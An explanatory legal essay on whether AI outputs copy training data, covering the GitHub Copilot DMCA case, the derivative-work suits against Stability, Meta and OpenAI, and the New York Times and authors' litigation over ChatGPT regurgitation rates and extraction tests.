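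A fine-tuned model can reproduce a book's text even for a user who has no wish to copy it. In the fine-tuned GPT-4o, 39.9 per cent of the verbatim runs longer than 20 words came from a different part of the book than the one the prompt described. With Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, 23 different prompts produced the same excerpt. A company that fine-tunes a model as a writing assistant could therefore give a published author's text to a customer who asked for a different scene, and neither would know.

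The number of users also matters. Cooper and colleagues imagine a million people who each happen to type the words that precede a memorized passage. If the model produces the passage once in a thousand tries, about a thousand of them will receive it, even though it is a rare result for any one user. The example assumes that a million people type those words, which may be true for the opening of a famous song but is very unlikely for a page in the middle of a thriller.

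Filters remove some memorized text before users see it. When Liu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, it often returned an empty reply with a notice that gave "recitation" as the reason for stopping and included the book's title. They infer that Google keeps copies of those books to recognize them, though a filter could also work from stored fingerprints of the text. Establishing how often memorized text reaches people who did not ask for it requires the companies' own logs, which is one reason ChatGPT's logs matter in the New York Times case.

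## GitHub Copilot and claims without a matching output

GitHub Copilot is autocomplete in the ordinary sense. When a programmer begins a function, it suggests the rest. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary and the world's largest host of open-source software, developed it with OpenAI, whose model had been trained on billions of lines of public code. Levi, Ghaemmaghami and Morgan (2024) recount in *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight Into How Courts View AI* that two anonymous programmers sued in November 2022. Their case, *Doe v. GitHub*, was among the first American lawsuits over generative AI. The programmers could describe how Copilot might copy their code, but they had trouble producing examples of it doing so.

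### What the programmers claimed

Open-source programmers let anyone reuse their code on certain conditions. The most common is attribution, which requires anyone who passes the code on to include the author's name, the copyright notice and the licence. The plaintiffs alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code for users without any of this information.

Instead of suing for ordinary copyright infringement, the programmers relied mainly on section 1202(b) of the copyright statute, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. It forbids intentionally removing or altering *copyright management information* (such as the title, the author's name, the copyright notice and the terms of use) without authority, or distributing copies of works knowing that someone has removed it. The defendant must also know, or have reason to know, that this will help or hide an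 infringement. The other main claim was that the defendants had breached the open-source licences, which the programmers treated as contracts.

Section 1202(b) offered the plaintiffs two practical advantages. An American author must register a work before suing for infringement, and few programmers register their code, but most courts that have considered the point do not require registration for a section 1202 claim. A successful claimant can also collect between $2,500 and $25,000 for each violation without proving any loss. In the original complaint, the plaintiffs assumed that each of Copilot's 1.2 million users had received one offending suggestion, counted three violations for each, and calculated damages of $9 billion.

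The drawback of a section 1202(b) claim is that it is narrower than an infringement claim. A near copy can infringe however the defendant produced it. Under section 1202(b), the claimant must show that somebody removed copyright management information, so the way Copilot produces its text became central to the case.

### How GitHub and Microsoft described Copilot

The programmers' complaint described Copilot as a system that finds statistical patterns in code and returns the most likely completion. GitHub and Microsoft (2023) used this description against them in a motion to dismiss. They argued that Copilot learns common functional concepts from a vast body of code and generates suggestions to suit the context. They said it was implausible that Copilot would ever produce the programmers' code, because the programmers had not alleged that their code was common enough to form a pattern.

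This is the strongest form of the generation claim, and the book experiments are evidence against it. Llama 3.1 70B retained one of Ta-Nehisi Coates's books, even though the book is far from ubiquitous. For next-token prediction, a "pattern" is just a sequence in which each token makes the next one very probable, so a single long passage can be one.

GitHub and Microsoft had a stronger argument about the plaintiffs' examples. In one, a plaintiff typed 22 lines of a function that sets up a game board, and Copilot supplied 18 more. The companies called it "inconceivable" that a real user would type those 22 lines by chance. The objection also has some force as evidence, because the 22 lines included the name of the game, the layout of the board and the number and type of pieces. A programmer who knew the game could probably write much of the rest without having seen the original. Another example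 was a list of chemical compounds in the same order as a list widely available on the internet. A common source for the plaintiff's code and Copilot's output is the most useful kind of innocent explanation, because the parties can check it.

The programmers used the autocomplete argument in reverse. They alleged that some of the code Copilot suggested from the file of one plaintiff, Doe 1, appeared in no other source file on GitHub, so Copilot could have learned it only from that file. If this was true, it was good evidence of copying in fact, and better than a close match in routine code that thousands of people have written. But the claim they brought required more than copying in fact.

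### Judge Tigar's three rulings

Judge Jon Tigar of the federal trial court in northern California ruled on three versions of the complaint. The first contained no example of Copilot reproducing any plaintiff's code, so in May 2023 he held that the plaintiffs lacked *standing* to seek damages, meaning that they had not shown the injury of their own that such a claim requires. They could still seek an injunction, since they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code in future. He also let the section 1202(b) claim proceed, because the complaint supported an inference that the defendants had designed Copilot to leave out the copyright information.

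The plaintiffs, now five programmers, then gave examples for three of them. When they typed the first few lines of one of Doe 2's functions, Copilot returned code that differed from Doe 2's only in a few "cosmetic" word choices. For Doe 5, they typed one complete software test and the name of the next, and alleged that Copilot completed the second test word for word.

The defendants replied that the plaintiffs had manufactured their own injury by prompting Copilot with their own code. Tigar rejected this in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). He compared the programmers to the "testers" whom the Supreme Court has allowed to sue over housing discrimination, and held that the injury came from the defendants' programs even though the plaintiffs had typed the prompts. The defendants objected that no real user would enter such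 prompts. He answered "Maybe so", but said that the Constitution did not require a real user to do so and that the amount of any damages was a separate matter. The ruling is an early answer to the claim about the user, but it decides only who may sue and leaves open who made the copy.

The court permanently dismissed the damages claims of programmers whose code Copilot had not been shown to produce. It also permanently dismissed the negligence, unjust enrichment and similar claims under state law, because federal copyright law displaces state claims that are really complaints about copying.

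The section 1202(b) claim also failed this time, on a point Tigar had not decided before. He agreed with the defendants that the section applies only when someone removes the information from an identical copy of the work. The plaintiffs had alleged that Copilot's output was often verbatim but "even more often" a modification, and he noted that their examples involved variations or functional equivalents. But his own summary of the complaint includes the Doe 5 test that Copilot allegedly completed verbatim, and the part of the ruling on identical copies does not mention that test.

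Without a limit like this rule, almost every infringement suit over a similar work that lacked the claimant's name would include a second claim with separate damages. The rule can look arbitrary, because a program that changed one variable name in a stolen function would avoid that claim. Earlier courts had adopted the rule in disputes over works such as architects' drawings, where the defendant had made its own similar work rather than removing the label from the claimant's.

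Tigar let the plaintiffs try again, and they added general evidence from an academic study of memorization and from GitHub's duplication detection filter. The filter compares a suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters in all, with public code on GitHub and can block a match. Users could turn the filter off, and the plaintiffs argued that Copilot would then inevitably suggest identical copies.

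In June 2024 Tigar dismissed the claim for the last time. The study had found that Copilot rarely produces memorized code in ordinary use, and mostly does so when a user supplies a long excerpt very similar to the training data. Tigar wrote that, at most, it showed that a user could theoretically prompt a match with someone else's code. The filter was no better as evidence, because although a company that builds one presumably expects some matches, its existence does not identify any of them, let alone one with a plaintiff's code. Tigar agreed with the defendants that the plaintiffs had not identified a "single example" of an identical copy, as quoted in Law360's *GitHub, OpenAI Get Developers' Copyright Claim Tossed*.

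The judge was right to distrust a general rate. The complaint cited an estimate that Copilot reproduces existing code about one per cent of the time, but that is weak evidence that it has reproduced any particular programmer's code. The same reasoning counts against AI developers, since Llama reproduced *Harry Potter* despite a low average rate.

### The Ninth Circuit and the missing notice

In September 2024 Tigar allowed the programmers to appeal on section 1202(b) before the case ended. According to Venable's *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2024), it was one of the first questions about AI that a trial judge had sent to an appeals court in this way. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, affirmed the dismissal on 16 September 2026.

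Miller (2026) wrote for a three-judge panel in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*. The panel agreed that the programmers had standing because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk of injury, but it rejected their claim, relying on the words "remove or alter". Miller reasoned that, on the programmers' own account, Copilot creates new works that never contained the notice rather than stripping it from existing copies.

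On this view, Copilot is like someone who writes out a poem from memory and leaves off the poet's name. That person has made a copy without the name but hasn't removed it, because it was never on that sheet of paper. Photocopying the poem with the name covered would be removing it.

An American appeals court has accepted a version of the generation claim, in a case where the complaint included examples of "essentially verbatim" output. The decision is important, but "new works" is not a finding that Copilot's output cannot infringe. The programmers had brought no infringement claim, and a copyist can infringe the right to reproduce a work without removing anything from a labelled copy, as George Harrison did with "He's So Fine".

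The court also refused to consider a second theory, about input, because the programmers had forfeited it. On that theory, a developer removes the notices earlier, while preparing training data. Because the court left this theory undecided, CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) goes too far in announcing that the Ninth Circuit had saved AI training. CCIA is a technology trade association that had filed a brief in the appeal. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, more accurately described the result as a refusal to expand a narrow provision into a new source of liability.

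Anthropic cited the decision a day later against a similar claim by music publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). Courts outside the Ninth Circuit need not follow it. Bersh's *Beyond Infringement* (2026) described a growing split among trial courts over section 1202 and AI, and argued that judges should decide the main copyright question on its merits rather than let this section sideline it. On 4 December 2026, the federal appeals court in New York revived two publishers' suit against OpenAI, which a trial judge had dismissed for lack of standing, according to McDermott's *Second Circuit Gives Publishers Second Chance in Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The appeals court did not decide whether OpenAI had removed any copyright information.

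The programmers still have their contract claims, which were not part of the appeal, but these may also depend on showing copying. The MIT License, one of the most popular, requires its notice to appear in all copies or "substantial portions" of the software. Version 3 of the GNU General Public License, which covered Doe 2's code, defines modifying a program as copying from it or adapting it in a way that requires copyright permission. To prove a breach, the programmers will probably have to show that a particular suggestion reproduced enough of a particular program for the licence's conditions to apply. That is close to the question they avoided by not suing for infringement.

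### The theory that every output infringes

Other copyright holders tried to make their case without any matching output. They noted that developers describe their own models as products of the training data, and concluded that everything a model produces is a derivative work of everything it trained on. American law gives authors the exclusive right to make derivative works, which it defines broadly as works "based upon" earlier ones, including any form in which someone may recast, transform or adapt a work.

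Visual artists made the argument in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a suit against the companies behind several image generators. In their complaint, they described Stable Diffusion as a collage tool that held compressed copies of its training images, but also conceded that no output was likely to closely match any specific training image. In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the complaint but let the artists amend it. He doubted that a derivative-work claim could survive unless they alleged something like substantial similarity, and he found it implausible that every training image was under copyright. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen's claim that Stability had copied her images to train the model went ahead.

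Three weeks later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected two versions of the theory. The plaintiffs argued that Meta's LLaMA models were themselves infringing derivative works, since they could not function without the expressive information taken from their books. Chhabria called this "nonsensical" because nobody could understand the models as a recasting or adaptation of any of the books. The plaintiffs also argued that every output was an infringing derivative work, but he dismissed that claim because they had not described the contents of any output.

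*Tremblay v. OpenAI* had the same result in February 2024. Paul Tremblay and other authors had attached ChatGPT's summaries of their books to the complaint, mainly as evidence that OpenAI had trained on the books. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín held that the plaintiffs could not just allege that every output infringed, but had to say which output was substantially similar, or similar at all, to which book. An accurate summary is also weak evidence of training on the book itself, since a model could have learned the plot from reviews.

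### Why judges ask for a particular output and a particular work

The Ninth Circuit applied this rule in *Litchfield v. Spielberg* (1984). Litchfield claimed that the film *E.T.* was a derivative work of her one-act musical, and argued that she therefore didn't need to prove substantial similarity. The court held that a work is derivative only if it takes a substantial amount of the earlier work's expression, so authors don't need permission merely because an earlier work influenced them. In the report accompanying the 1976 Copyright Act, Congress had similarly written that the later work must incorporate a portion of the earlier one in some form.

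The authors had one serious answer. In some cases a claimant need not prove substantial similarity, because nobody disputes that the defendant copied the work outright. In *Range Road Music v. East Coast Foods* (2012), for example, a restaurant had allowed performances of the songs themselves, so there was nothing to compare. The authors said that the developers had likewise copied their books whole during training. But an admission that a developer copied a book for training does not show what a text produced for a user contains. The separate claims about training survived these rulings because neither Meta nor OpenAI had asked for their dismissal at that stage. In 2025, Chhabria ruled that Meta's training on these authors' books was fair use.

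A single harmless output shows the problem with the theory that every output infringes every work in the training data. If LLaMA writes a recipe for lentil soup, the theory implies that the recipe infringes nearly all of the roughly 200,000 books in Books3. If all of them were in copyright and registered, the ordinary statutory minimum of $750 per work would come to $150 million. Yet removing Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* from the training data would almost certainly leave the recipe unchanged. The recipe therefore passes the counterfactual test for independent creation, just as it passes the similarity test.

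The two tests give different results when a user asks for an imitation of a particular artist. A model that had never seen Sarah Andersen's cartoons could not draw in her manner, so the output depends on her work. But copyright does not protect style, and the output may share no protected expression with any one cartoon. In that case she has no claim over the image under the similarity requirement, even though the developer has plainly drawn value from her work. This is the strongest objection to the requirement, but it is an objection to the limits of copyright and would apply equally to a human illustrator who had studied her cartoons. If she has a remedy, it is more likely to come from the claim about training.

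A second objection to requiring a matching output is that claimants cannot see what the model produces for other people, and a filter may hide a match. But claimants can run their own prompts, and Judge Tigar accepted such tests for standing. If a claim about training survives, they may also get access to the model and its usage logs before trial. The requirement is hardest on claimants who have only an output claim and cannot test a closed system.

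Similarity is not enough to infringe the copyright in a sound recording. Under section 114(b) of the copyright statute, the owner of a recording cannot stop someone from independently recording other sounds, even in close imitation of the original, though the imitation may still infringe the copyright in the song. Tony Justice, a country musician, brought a proposed class action, *Justice v. Uncharted Labs*, against the company that makes the music generator Udio. He cannot win on the recording just by showing that an output resembles his voice or his band. The claim that a model generates rather than copies has support in the statute here that it lacks for books, because a developer can argue that its model synthesizes every sound afresh. It is harder to say whether a synthesized track that reproduces a recording almost exactly counts as "independent", but the word suggests that how the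 model arrived at the sounds would matter.

### When the claimant can show reproduction

Chhabria and Martínez-Olguín dismissed the output claims because the authors had not identified a similar output. Neither judge held that text produced by prediction could never be a copy, so the rulings protect developers from sweeping claims but do not protect the method of generation itself. A claimant can supply what was missing by producing a matching passage, and the New York Times and several book authors suing OpenAI later put similar outputs before the court.

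Chhabria's ruling on outputs has held up better than his remark that there was no way to see the models themselves as an adaptation of any book. The remark still looks right for the lead plaintiff's own *Sandman Slim*, since researchers could extract almost none of it. But a judge could not say the same so easily if the complaint included the *Harry Potter* results.

*Andersen* shows how much the allegations matter. The artists had relied on the bare assertion that every output was derivative. Their amended complaint, which added plaintiffs and made the video company Runway a defendant, instead cited research in which Stable Diffusion had reproduced training images, along with Emad Mostaque's boast about compression. In August 2024 Orrick let the infringement claims proceed, including the claim that Stability had induced others to infringe by distributing the model. He found it plausible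 that Stable Diffusion was built to a significant extent on copyrighted works and that running it necessarily invoked copies or protected elements of them. He dismissed the section 1202 claims for good because the outputs were not identical to the artists' works.

Stability argued that any reproduction of training images was a glitch, while the artists said it was part of the design. Orrick left that dispute for a later stage, when both sides would have evidence. He also held that the artists' claim could proceed for now even if the model contained the images only as mathematical representations.

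## The New York Times and book authors against OpenAI

Unlike the programmers and most of the novelists who sued in California, the copyright holders suing OpenAI in New York have AI output to compare with their own work. Sidney Stein, a federal judge in Manhattan, has handled their suits together since April 2025 under the name *In re OpenAI*. The news plaintiffs are the New York Times, a group of eight newspapers that includes the New York Daily News, the digital publisher Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. A proposed class of book authors includes George R. R. Martin, John Grisham and Jonathan Franzen. Microsoft, OpenAI's investor and partner, is a co-defendant in several of the cases.

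### The Times's exhibit

The Times attached a hundred examples to its complaint of December 2023, in a document the parties call Exhibit J. For each example, the Times gave the opening of an article to GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable model at the time, and let the model continue. The exhibit prints the continuation beside the published article, and long stretches are the same word for word.

OpenAI replied on its blog in January 2024 that regurgitation was "a rare bug". The next month it told the court that the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get its examples. The company still maintains in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the newspaper manipulated its prompts to "manufacture forced regurgitation".

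OpenAI did not deny that the text came from its model, and a large number of attempts does not account for it. If the Times made 50,000 attempts to get its hundred examples, it succeeded once every 500 tries, which is twice the one-in-a-thousand rate that researchers treat as strong evidence of memorization. The rate for the articles in the exhibit would be higher, since some attempts presumably targeted articles that the model never reproduced.

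The objection to the prompts has more substance, because the Times supplied part of each article itself. But it is weaker here than for the 22 lines of code in the Copilot case, because newspapers often show the opening of an article for free and charge for the rest. A reader stopped by a paywall therefore has the same text that the Times typed in.

The parties were still arguing about the exhibit in 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026), OpenAI asked in March for the prompts behind it and for testimony from the consultant who worked on it. The publishers say that OpenAI had searched its own logs for the exhibit's examples soon after the Times sued, but the results are redacted (News Plaintiffs, 2026).

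### Users who infringe and summaries that do not

Stein ruled on the first round of motions on 4 April 2025. OpenAI had not asked him to dismiss the Times's main claim over outputs, that OpenAI itself infringes when ChatGPT reproduces an article, so that claim went ahead without a ruling. He had to decide whether the publishers could also sue for *contributory infringement*, a form of secondary liability. Under this claim, ChatGPT's users make the infringing copies and OpenAI is liable for helping them.

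OpenAI said that it had not known of any specific infringement by a user, but Stein held that the publishers did not have to show such knowledge. Their allegations of widely publicized infringement and their numerous examples of infringing output made it plausible that users were infringing and that OpenAI knew or should have known. Even if OpenAI showed that its users were responsible for the copying, it might therefore still be liable for their infringement. The Supreme Court has since made such claims harder to win. In *Cox v. Sony* (March 2026), a case about an internet provider, it held that knowing of customers' infringement is not enough without intent. The contributory infringement claim against OpenAI may since have been dismissed, because OpenAI lists orders of 6 August 2026 dismissing further claims by the Times and Ziff Davis, and its motion against the publishers a month later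 has no section on contributory infringement.

The Center for Investigative Reporting also claimed that ChatGPT's summaries of its articles were unlawful abridgments, but Stein dismissed the claim. The summaries shared facts and ideas with the articles, and copyright does not protect facts or ideas.

### A summary of *A Game of Thrones*

Six months later, a claim involving summaries had a different result. The book authors claimed that ChatGPT infringed by producing summaries of their novels and outlines for sequels. OpenAI asked Stein to dismiss the claim, arguing that the outputs were not similar enough to the books, and on 27 October 2025 he refused. His examples were a detailed ChatGPT summary of Martin's *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel to *A Clash of Kings*, the second novel in the series.

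Stein compared the works as an observer would after setting the unprotected elements aside, which is the test New York's federal courts use when a work mixes protected and unprotected material. He concluded that a jury could find the summary substantially similar to the novel because it repeated the plot, characters and themes and kept some of the book's overall feel. A jury could also find the outline similar because it used Martin's characters and setting. He did not decide whether either output was fair use.

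The two rulings on summaries are consistent because a news article consists largely of facts, which anyone may restate, whereas Martin invented the events of his novel. The federal appeals court in New York took the same view of human writers in 1993, when it held that a book recounting the plots of *Twin Peaks* episodes in detail infringed the show's copyright. The ruling on Martin's novel also differs from *Tremblay*, where the plaintiffs offered ChatGPT's summaries mainly as evidence of training.

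This result is awkward for the autocomplete argument. The generation claim fails as a defence even for summaries, the kind of output it fits best. When ChatGPT summarises a novel, it composes new sentences, and no sequence of tokens from the novel needs to have a high probability. But US copyright in a novel covers the detailed plot and the characters as well as the exact words, so a person who retells the whole story in new prose can infringe even though they wrote every sentence.

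Extraction experiments and searches of chat logs detect matching words, so they miss a plot retold in different words. A model may have learned the plot from reviews and fan sites rather than from the book, but that would not help OpenAI much, since copying protected expression through an intermediate source is still copying.

OpenAI (2026), in its motion for summary judgment against the authors, disputes market harm by describing the summaries as short recitations of plot and character, no different from those on Wikipedia or Goodreads, to which the authors have apparently never objected. Martin's website links to sites with chapter-by-chapter summaries of some of his books. OpenAI finds it implausible that anybody who wanted to read Franzen's 576-page *The Corrections* would settle for a short summary. These are good points about fair use and damages, but they do little to show that the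 summary of *A Game of Thrones* copied nothing protected. They also show a problem with the October ruling, which could reach many fan websites if courts applied it without a generous view of fair use.

### Ziff Davis and the capacity to copy

Stein's third ruling on outputs, *Opinion & Order* (2025), addressed the complaint by Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, Mashable and the games site IGN. The disputed output claim fell under the part of section 1202(b) that forbids distributing copies of a work stripped of its copyright management information.

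OpenAI argued that only Ziff Davis's own lawyers and experts had induced ChatGPT to produce the articles, so nobody had distributed anything to the public. Stein rejected this, reasoning that if Ziff Davis could prompt ChatGPT to produce its articles, it was plausible that other people had received them. At the complaint stage, it was enough to establish ChatGPT's "capacity for generating outputs of the type Ziff Davis complains of".

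OpenAI also described its outputs as a public display of text rather than a distribution of copies. Distributing a copy, unlike displaying one, involves a transfer of ownership. Stein let the claim proceed partly because of the company's terms of use, under which, according to Ziff Davis, OpenAI purports to transfer ownership of each output to the user.

Stein also found that Ziff Davis had alleged complete copies, but he based this on a sample of training data that OpenAI had published on GitHub, not on ChatGPT's output. Ziff Davis alleged that hundreds of its articles appeared in the sample in full without their copyright management information. OpenAI objected that some of the ChatGPT examples included links to the source, but Stein said he need not decide the point because the published data had no links.

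The method of generation did not help OpenAI in any of the three rulings. Each claim succeeded or failed on a comparison of texts and on allegations about who received them. The Ziff Davis ruling mentions prediction only in its background, where Stein summarized the complaint's account of training, and there it favours the publisher. According to that account, training a model to guess hidden tokens leads it to memorize training material, and it can then reproduce substantial portions of that material when given the right prompt.

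### How OpenAI describes its models

In early September 2026 all sides asked Stein for summary judgment. In its motion against the book authors, OpenAI describes next-word prediction in detail and says the model does not store any particular excerpt of its training text. It compares the model to a student who learns from practice papers and then sits an exam with new questions. OpenAI says its main measure of success is how well a model predicts text it was not trained on.

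The finished model, OpenAI writes, composes its sentences through word-by-word prediction and "not by reproducing training data".

OpenAI explains that training treats a passage that appears hundreds of times in different sources like a common idiom. The model may then encode the passage as it encodes "the grass is always greener", and continue it verbatim when given the opening. OpenAI concedes that "nothing in the pretraining process allows a model to distinguish" phrases that are common in the language from phrases that are common because a copyrighted work is popular.

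The concession removes the contrast that the earlier sentence depends on, because by OpenAI's own account the same process produces both new and copied text. The comparison with the student has the same problem. A student can do well on the real exam and still have memorized some of the practice answers, and OpenAI's score on unseen text measures only the equivalent of exam performance.

OpenAI uses the description for a narrower purpose, where it is more persuasive. Under the first fair use factor, a court considers why the defendant copied, and a company that tests its models on unseen text and tries to suppress regurgitation probably did not train them to reprint novels. OpenAI says it removes duplicates from the training data, adjusts the training to discourage memorization, trains the finished model to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and filters the output. The output filter is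 a *Bloom filter*, a compact index that can quickly tell whether a phrase is probably on a list. OpenAI filled the list by testing which sequences its models were prone to regurgitate. This is sensible engineering, but a company can make such a list only by finding memorized text in its models.

The book authors use the same technology against OpenAI. Class Plaintiffs (2026) treat it as undisputed that training is a process of guess-and-check against the real text. They cite an internal OpenAI presentation for the claim that the training objective made its "models want to regurgitate", and an employee's statement that a model is "determined by your dataset, nothing else". Both remarks support copying in fact, but the second is weaker evidence than the plaintiffs suggest, because they first present it as a comment on what drives a model's performance and later as a larger claim about what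 a model generates.

The book authors quote a post by Tarun Gogineni, whom OpenAI hired to improve its models' writing. Two years after Martin sued, Gogineni wrote that even if Martin died early "GPT-5 will autocomplete his series". A model cannot copy a novel that Martin has not written, but it could copy the characters and story of the existing ones, as the outline in Stein's October ruling arguably did. The remark shows that somebody at OpenAI wanted a model to continue the series. The authors' motion is based on OpenAI downloading books, training on them and distributing them, not on outputs, so they offer the remark as evidence that OpenAI trained its models to replace writers.

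### Twenty-four matches in 20 million conversations

In its motion against the publishers, *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), OpenAI relies on its expert's search for the publishers' articles in 20 million logs of real ChatGPT conversations. The expert found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation, or 0.00012 per cent. Experts for the other side also ran searches, and the table converts all the reported rates into matches per 100 million conversations.

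| Who searched | Works searched for | Matches per 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | All the publishers' articles | 120 |
| Experts for the Times and the Daily News group | Their own articles | 110 |
| Ziff Davis's expert | Its own articles | 20 |
| Center for Investigative Reporting's expert | Its own articles | 8 |
| The Intercept's expert | Its own articles | 2 |
| OpenAI's expert | The authors' books | 70 |
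| The authors' expert | The authors' books | 30 |

The searches did not all cover the same logs. The Intercept's rate would amount to less than half a conversation in 20 million, so it must come from a bigger pool. The authors' expert used 108 million conversations, which equals the sum of the 20 million sample and two older collections of 78 million and 10 million.

OpenAI doesn't give a minimum match length for its total of 24. The longest verbatim passages it reports from the news searches have 29 and 43 words. Of the 14 matches with books, which include near-verbatim ones, twelve have 32 words or fewer and the others have 67 and 122. Most of the book matches are shorter than the roughly 37 words that extraction researchers usually require, and some may not be evidence of memorization. Some matches may be quotations that many newspapers printed.

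Other copied passages may have come from the web through Browse, OpenAI's name for ChatGPT's web search. The sample of 20 million conversations includes some that used Browse, but the two older collections do not. A sentence copied from a fetched page isn't evidence that the model's weights contain the text, but it can still infringe. The claim that the model generates text rather than copying it is weakest in these cases because the source text is in the prompt. OpenAI responds that Browse extracts facts and limits how many words from one source can appear in a reply.

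### What the publishers say about the sample

The publishers dispute both the sample and OpenAI's account of how it came about. They first asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the cost, and the parties settled on 20 million consumer conversations, chosen to be as representative as possible. OpenAI then refused to hand them all over, arguing that by the publishers' own admission more than 99.99 per cent had nothing to do with the claims over outputs (OpenAI, 2025). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to produce them, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

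The first version of the sample had 19 billion redactions, and Wang called it "unusable". A cleaner version followed a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say that by then OpenAI had replaced a tenth of the chosen conversations with others, partly because it kept deleting logs after Wang ordered it to preserve them, though the figures they itemize come to nearer 9 per cent. They also say that OpenAI destroyed nearly all the logs of its API, the channel through which software developers use its models. The API logs matter for Exhibit J because OpenAI searched them for the exhibit's examples, while the sample contains only ChatGPT conversations.

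The replacements alone cannot have changed the result much. If two million deleted conversations had contained regurgitation at ten times the rate of the rest, they would have added about 24 matches, roughly doubling the total to 48 in 20 million. The loss of the API logs is more serious because nobody can now estimate what they contained.

The publishers mainly accuse OpenAI of not being candid with the court. OpenAI repeatedly told the court that it had no practical way to search its logs for their articles, but the publishers say its witness admitted otherwise in April 2026. OpenAI had built tools to search its training data and ChatGPT conversations under the name Project Giraffe, and by June 2023 it had assembled the collection of 78 million conversations with personal details removed. OpenAI has said that the project answered a different question from the one the publishers were asking,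 that the collection was unrepresentative, and that the publishers had been able to inspect it since April 2025.

They have asked Stein's court to bar OpenAI from using the sample for any purpose and to treat "substantial and systematic" regurgitation as established. If the court grants the first request, OpenAI can no longer use the figure of 24. The second would be a penalty, not a finding about ChatGPT, and the evidence now in the record does not support it. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that Wang ordered production of 88 million logs from before OpenAI introduced its filter, where one would expect more regurgitation. Yet the experts' opening reports identified only 68 instances in all 108 million conversations, about half the rate in the 20 million sample. Differences in the experts' methods and the absence of Browse from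 the older logs may each explain part of the lower rate.

### What the rate proves

One match in about 830,000 conversations is good evidence that ChatGPT's users seldom receive verbatim news articles, but it does little to show whether OpenAI copied a given article. Copying in fact concerns a particular passage, and a passage that ChatGPT outputs once in a billion conversations may still have come from the training data.

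A low rate can also produce a large number of reproductions. The publishers say that OpenAI holds tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations in compressed storage. At the sample's rate, every ten billion would contain about 12,000 verbatim reproductions, or roughly 8,000 to 18,000 allowing for chance variation in a count as small as 24. The sample is even less informative about any single article. If an article never appears in the 20 million conversations, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is still about 1,500 reproductions in every ten billion.

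The rate in the brief is also a share of all 20 million conversations. Most people who open ChatGPT want help with an email or their homework, and their conversations lower the rate without showing what happens when somebody asks about a news story. OpenAI itself says that fewer than 2,000 of the conversations relate to the claims over outputs. Twenty-four is at least 1.2 per cent of those, which is ten thousand times the rate in the brief. The comparison is rough because the publishers made their concession before anyone had finished searching.

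Frequency matters to remedies and to fair use. US law gives a successful claimant one statutory award per work, however many copies the defendant made. Twenty-four articles at the ordinary minimum of $750 would bring $18,000. The publishers concentrate on training because it involves far more articles. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, they assert rights in more than 10.8 million articles, and OpenAI says the publishers' own experts find only 6.3 million in the training data. If each of those 6.3 million counts as a separate work, the minimum award is about $4.7 billion.

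The figures of 24 and 10.8 million are compatible because the first counts matches in conversations with users and the second counts articles in the lawsuit. The publishers' strict test of copying applies to training data. The Times and the Daily News group ask for judgment only on articles where 80 per cent of all three-word sequences appear in the defendants' copy and the two texts share a run of 16 words. They leave the rest to a jury.

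OpenAI's fair use defence relies on *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), in which the federal appeals court in New York allowed Google to scan millions of books and show short snippets. It did so even though persistent searchers had recovered 16 per cent of a book. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT reveals far less, and does so by accident. This is its best use of the low rate at which ChatGPT reproduces text, because the court cared about how much text reached the public and whether it could replace the original.

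### Deliberate attempts to extract the works

Both sides also tested the models directly. OpenAI's expert asked the models about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. He then used more aggressive prompts on 19 articles and recovered 2.3 per cent of their text on average. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, some on non-public models, and got part of the text of fewer than 2.6 per cent of the articles. They recovered less than 4.4 per cent of each of those articles on average.

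OpenAI presents these as tiny results from an extreme effort, which is fair for the typical article. But the Times alone is suing over six million articles, and if the 2.6 per cent proportion held for them, it would come to nearly 157,000. A few articles could also come out at length despite the average of 44 words, as *Harry Potter* did despite the average for Books3.

The authors' expert made 5.3 million attempts, mostly by giving the model a passage and telling it to continue word for word. About one in 190 succeeded. Only three excerpts exceeded 300 words, all from Martin's *A Game of Thrones*, and the longest was 1,899 consecutive words. OpenAI stresses that the longest excerpt is 0.6 per cent of the novel and appears in the free sample on Amazon.

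Neither point affects the question of copying. A run of 1,899 words is about 2,500 tokens. Even at the 48 per cent per token that Llama 3.1 70B reached on its best passage of an unseen novel, the chance of getting 2,500 tokens in a row right is around one in 10⁸⁰⁰, which is still negligible after 5.3 million attempts. The model had memorized the passage. Whether it learned the passage from a pirated copy or from Amazon's sample matters to the claim about downloading, but not to the question of copying, because both contain Martin's words.

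The excerpt is also strong evidence against the general form of the generation claim for this model, but it helps only Martin. For nearly all the other books in the suit, the published figures fit OpenAI's description of models that learned from a book but cannot recite it.

### What the September motions leave undecided

OpenAI does not ask Stein to rule that its outputs are lawful. In a footnote to each motion, it says that a claim over any particular output would need a separate infringement analysis, which the court need not undertake to find that training was fair use. It offers the conversation logs as evidence about the purpose and effect of training, and to rebut the claim that it removed copyright notices to conceal infringement. On the latter, its expert found that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of the 68 instances, usually because the prompt had supplied the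 title or the text.

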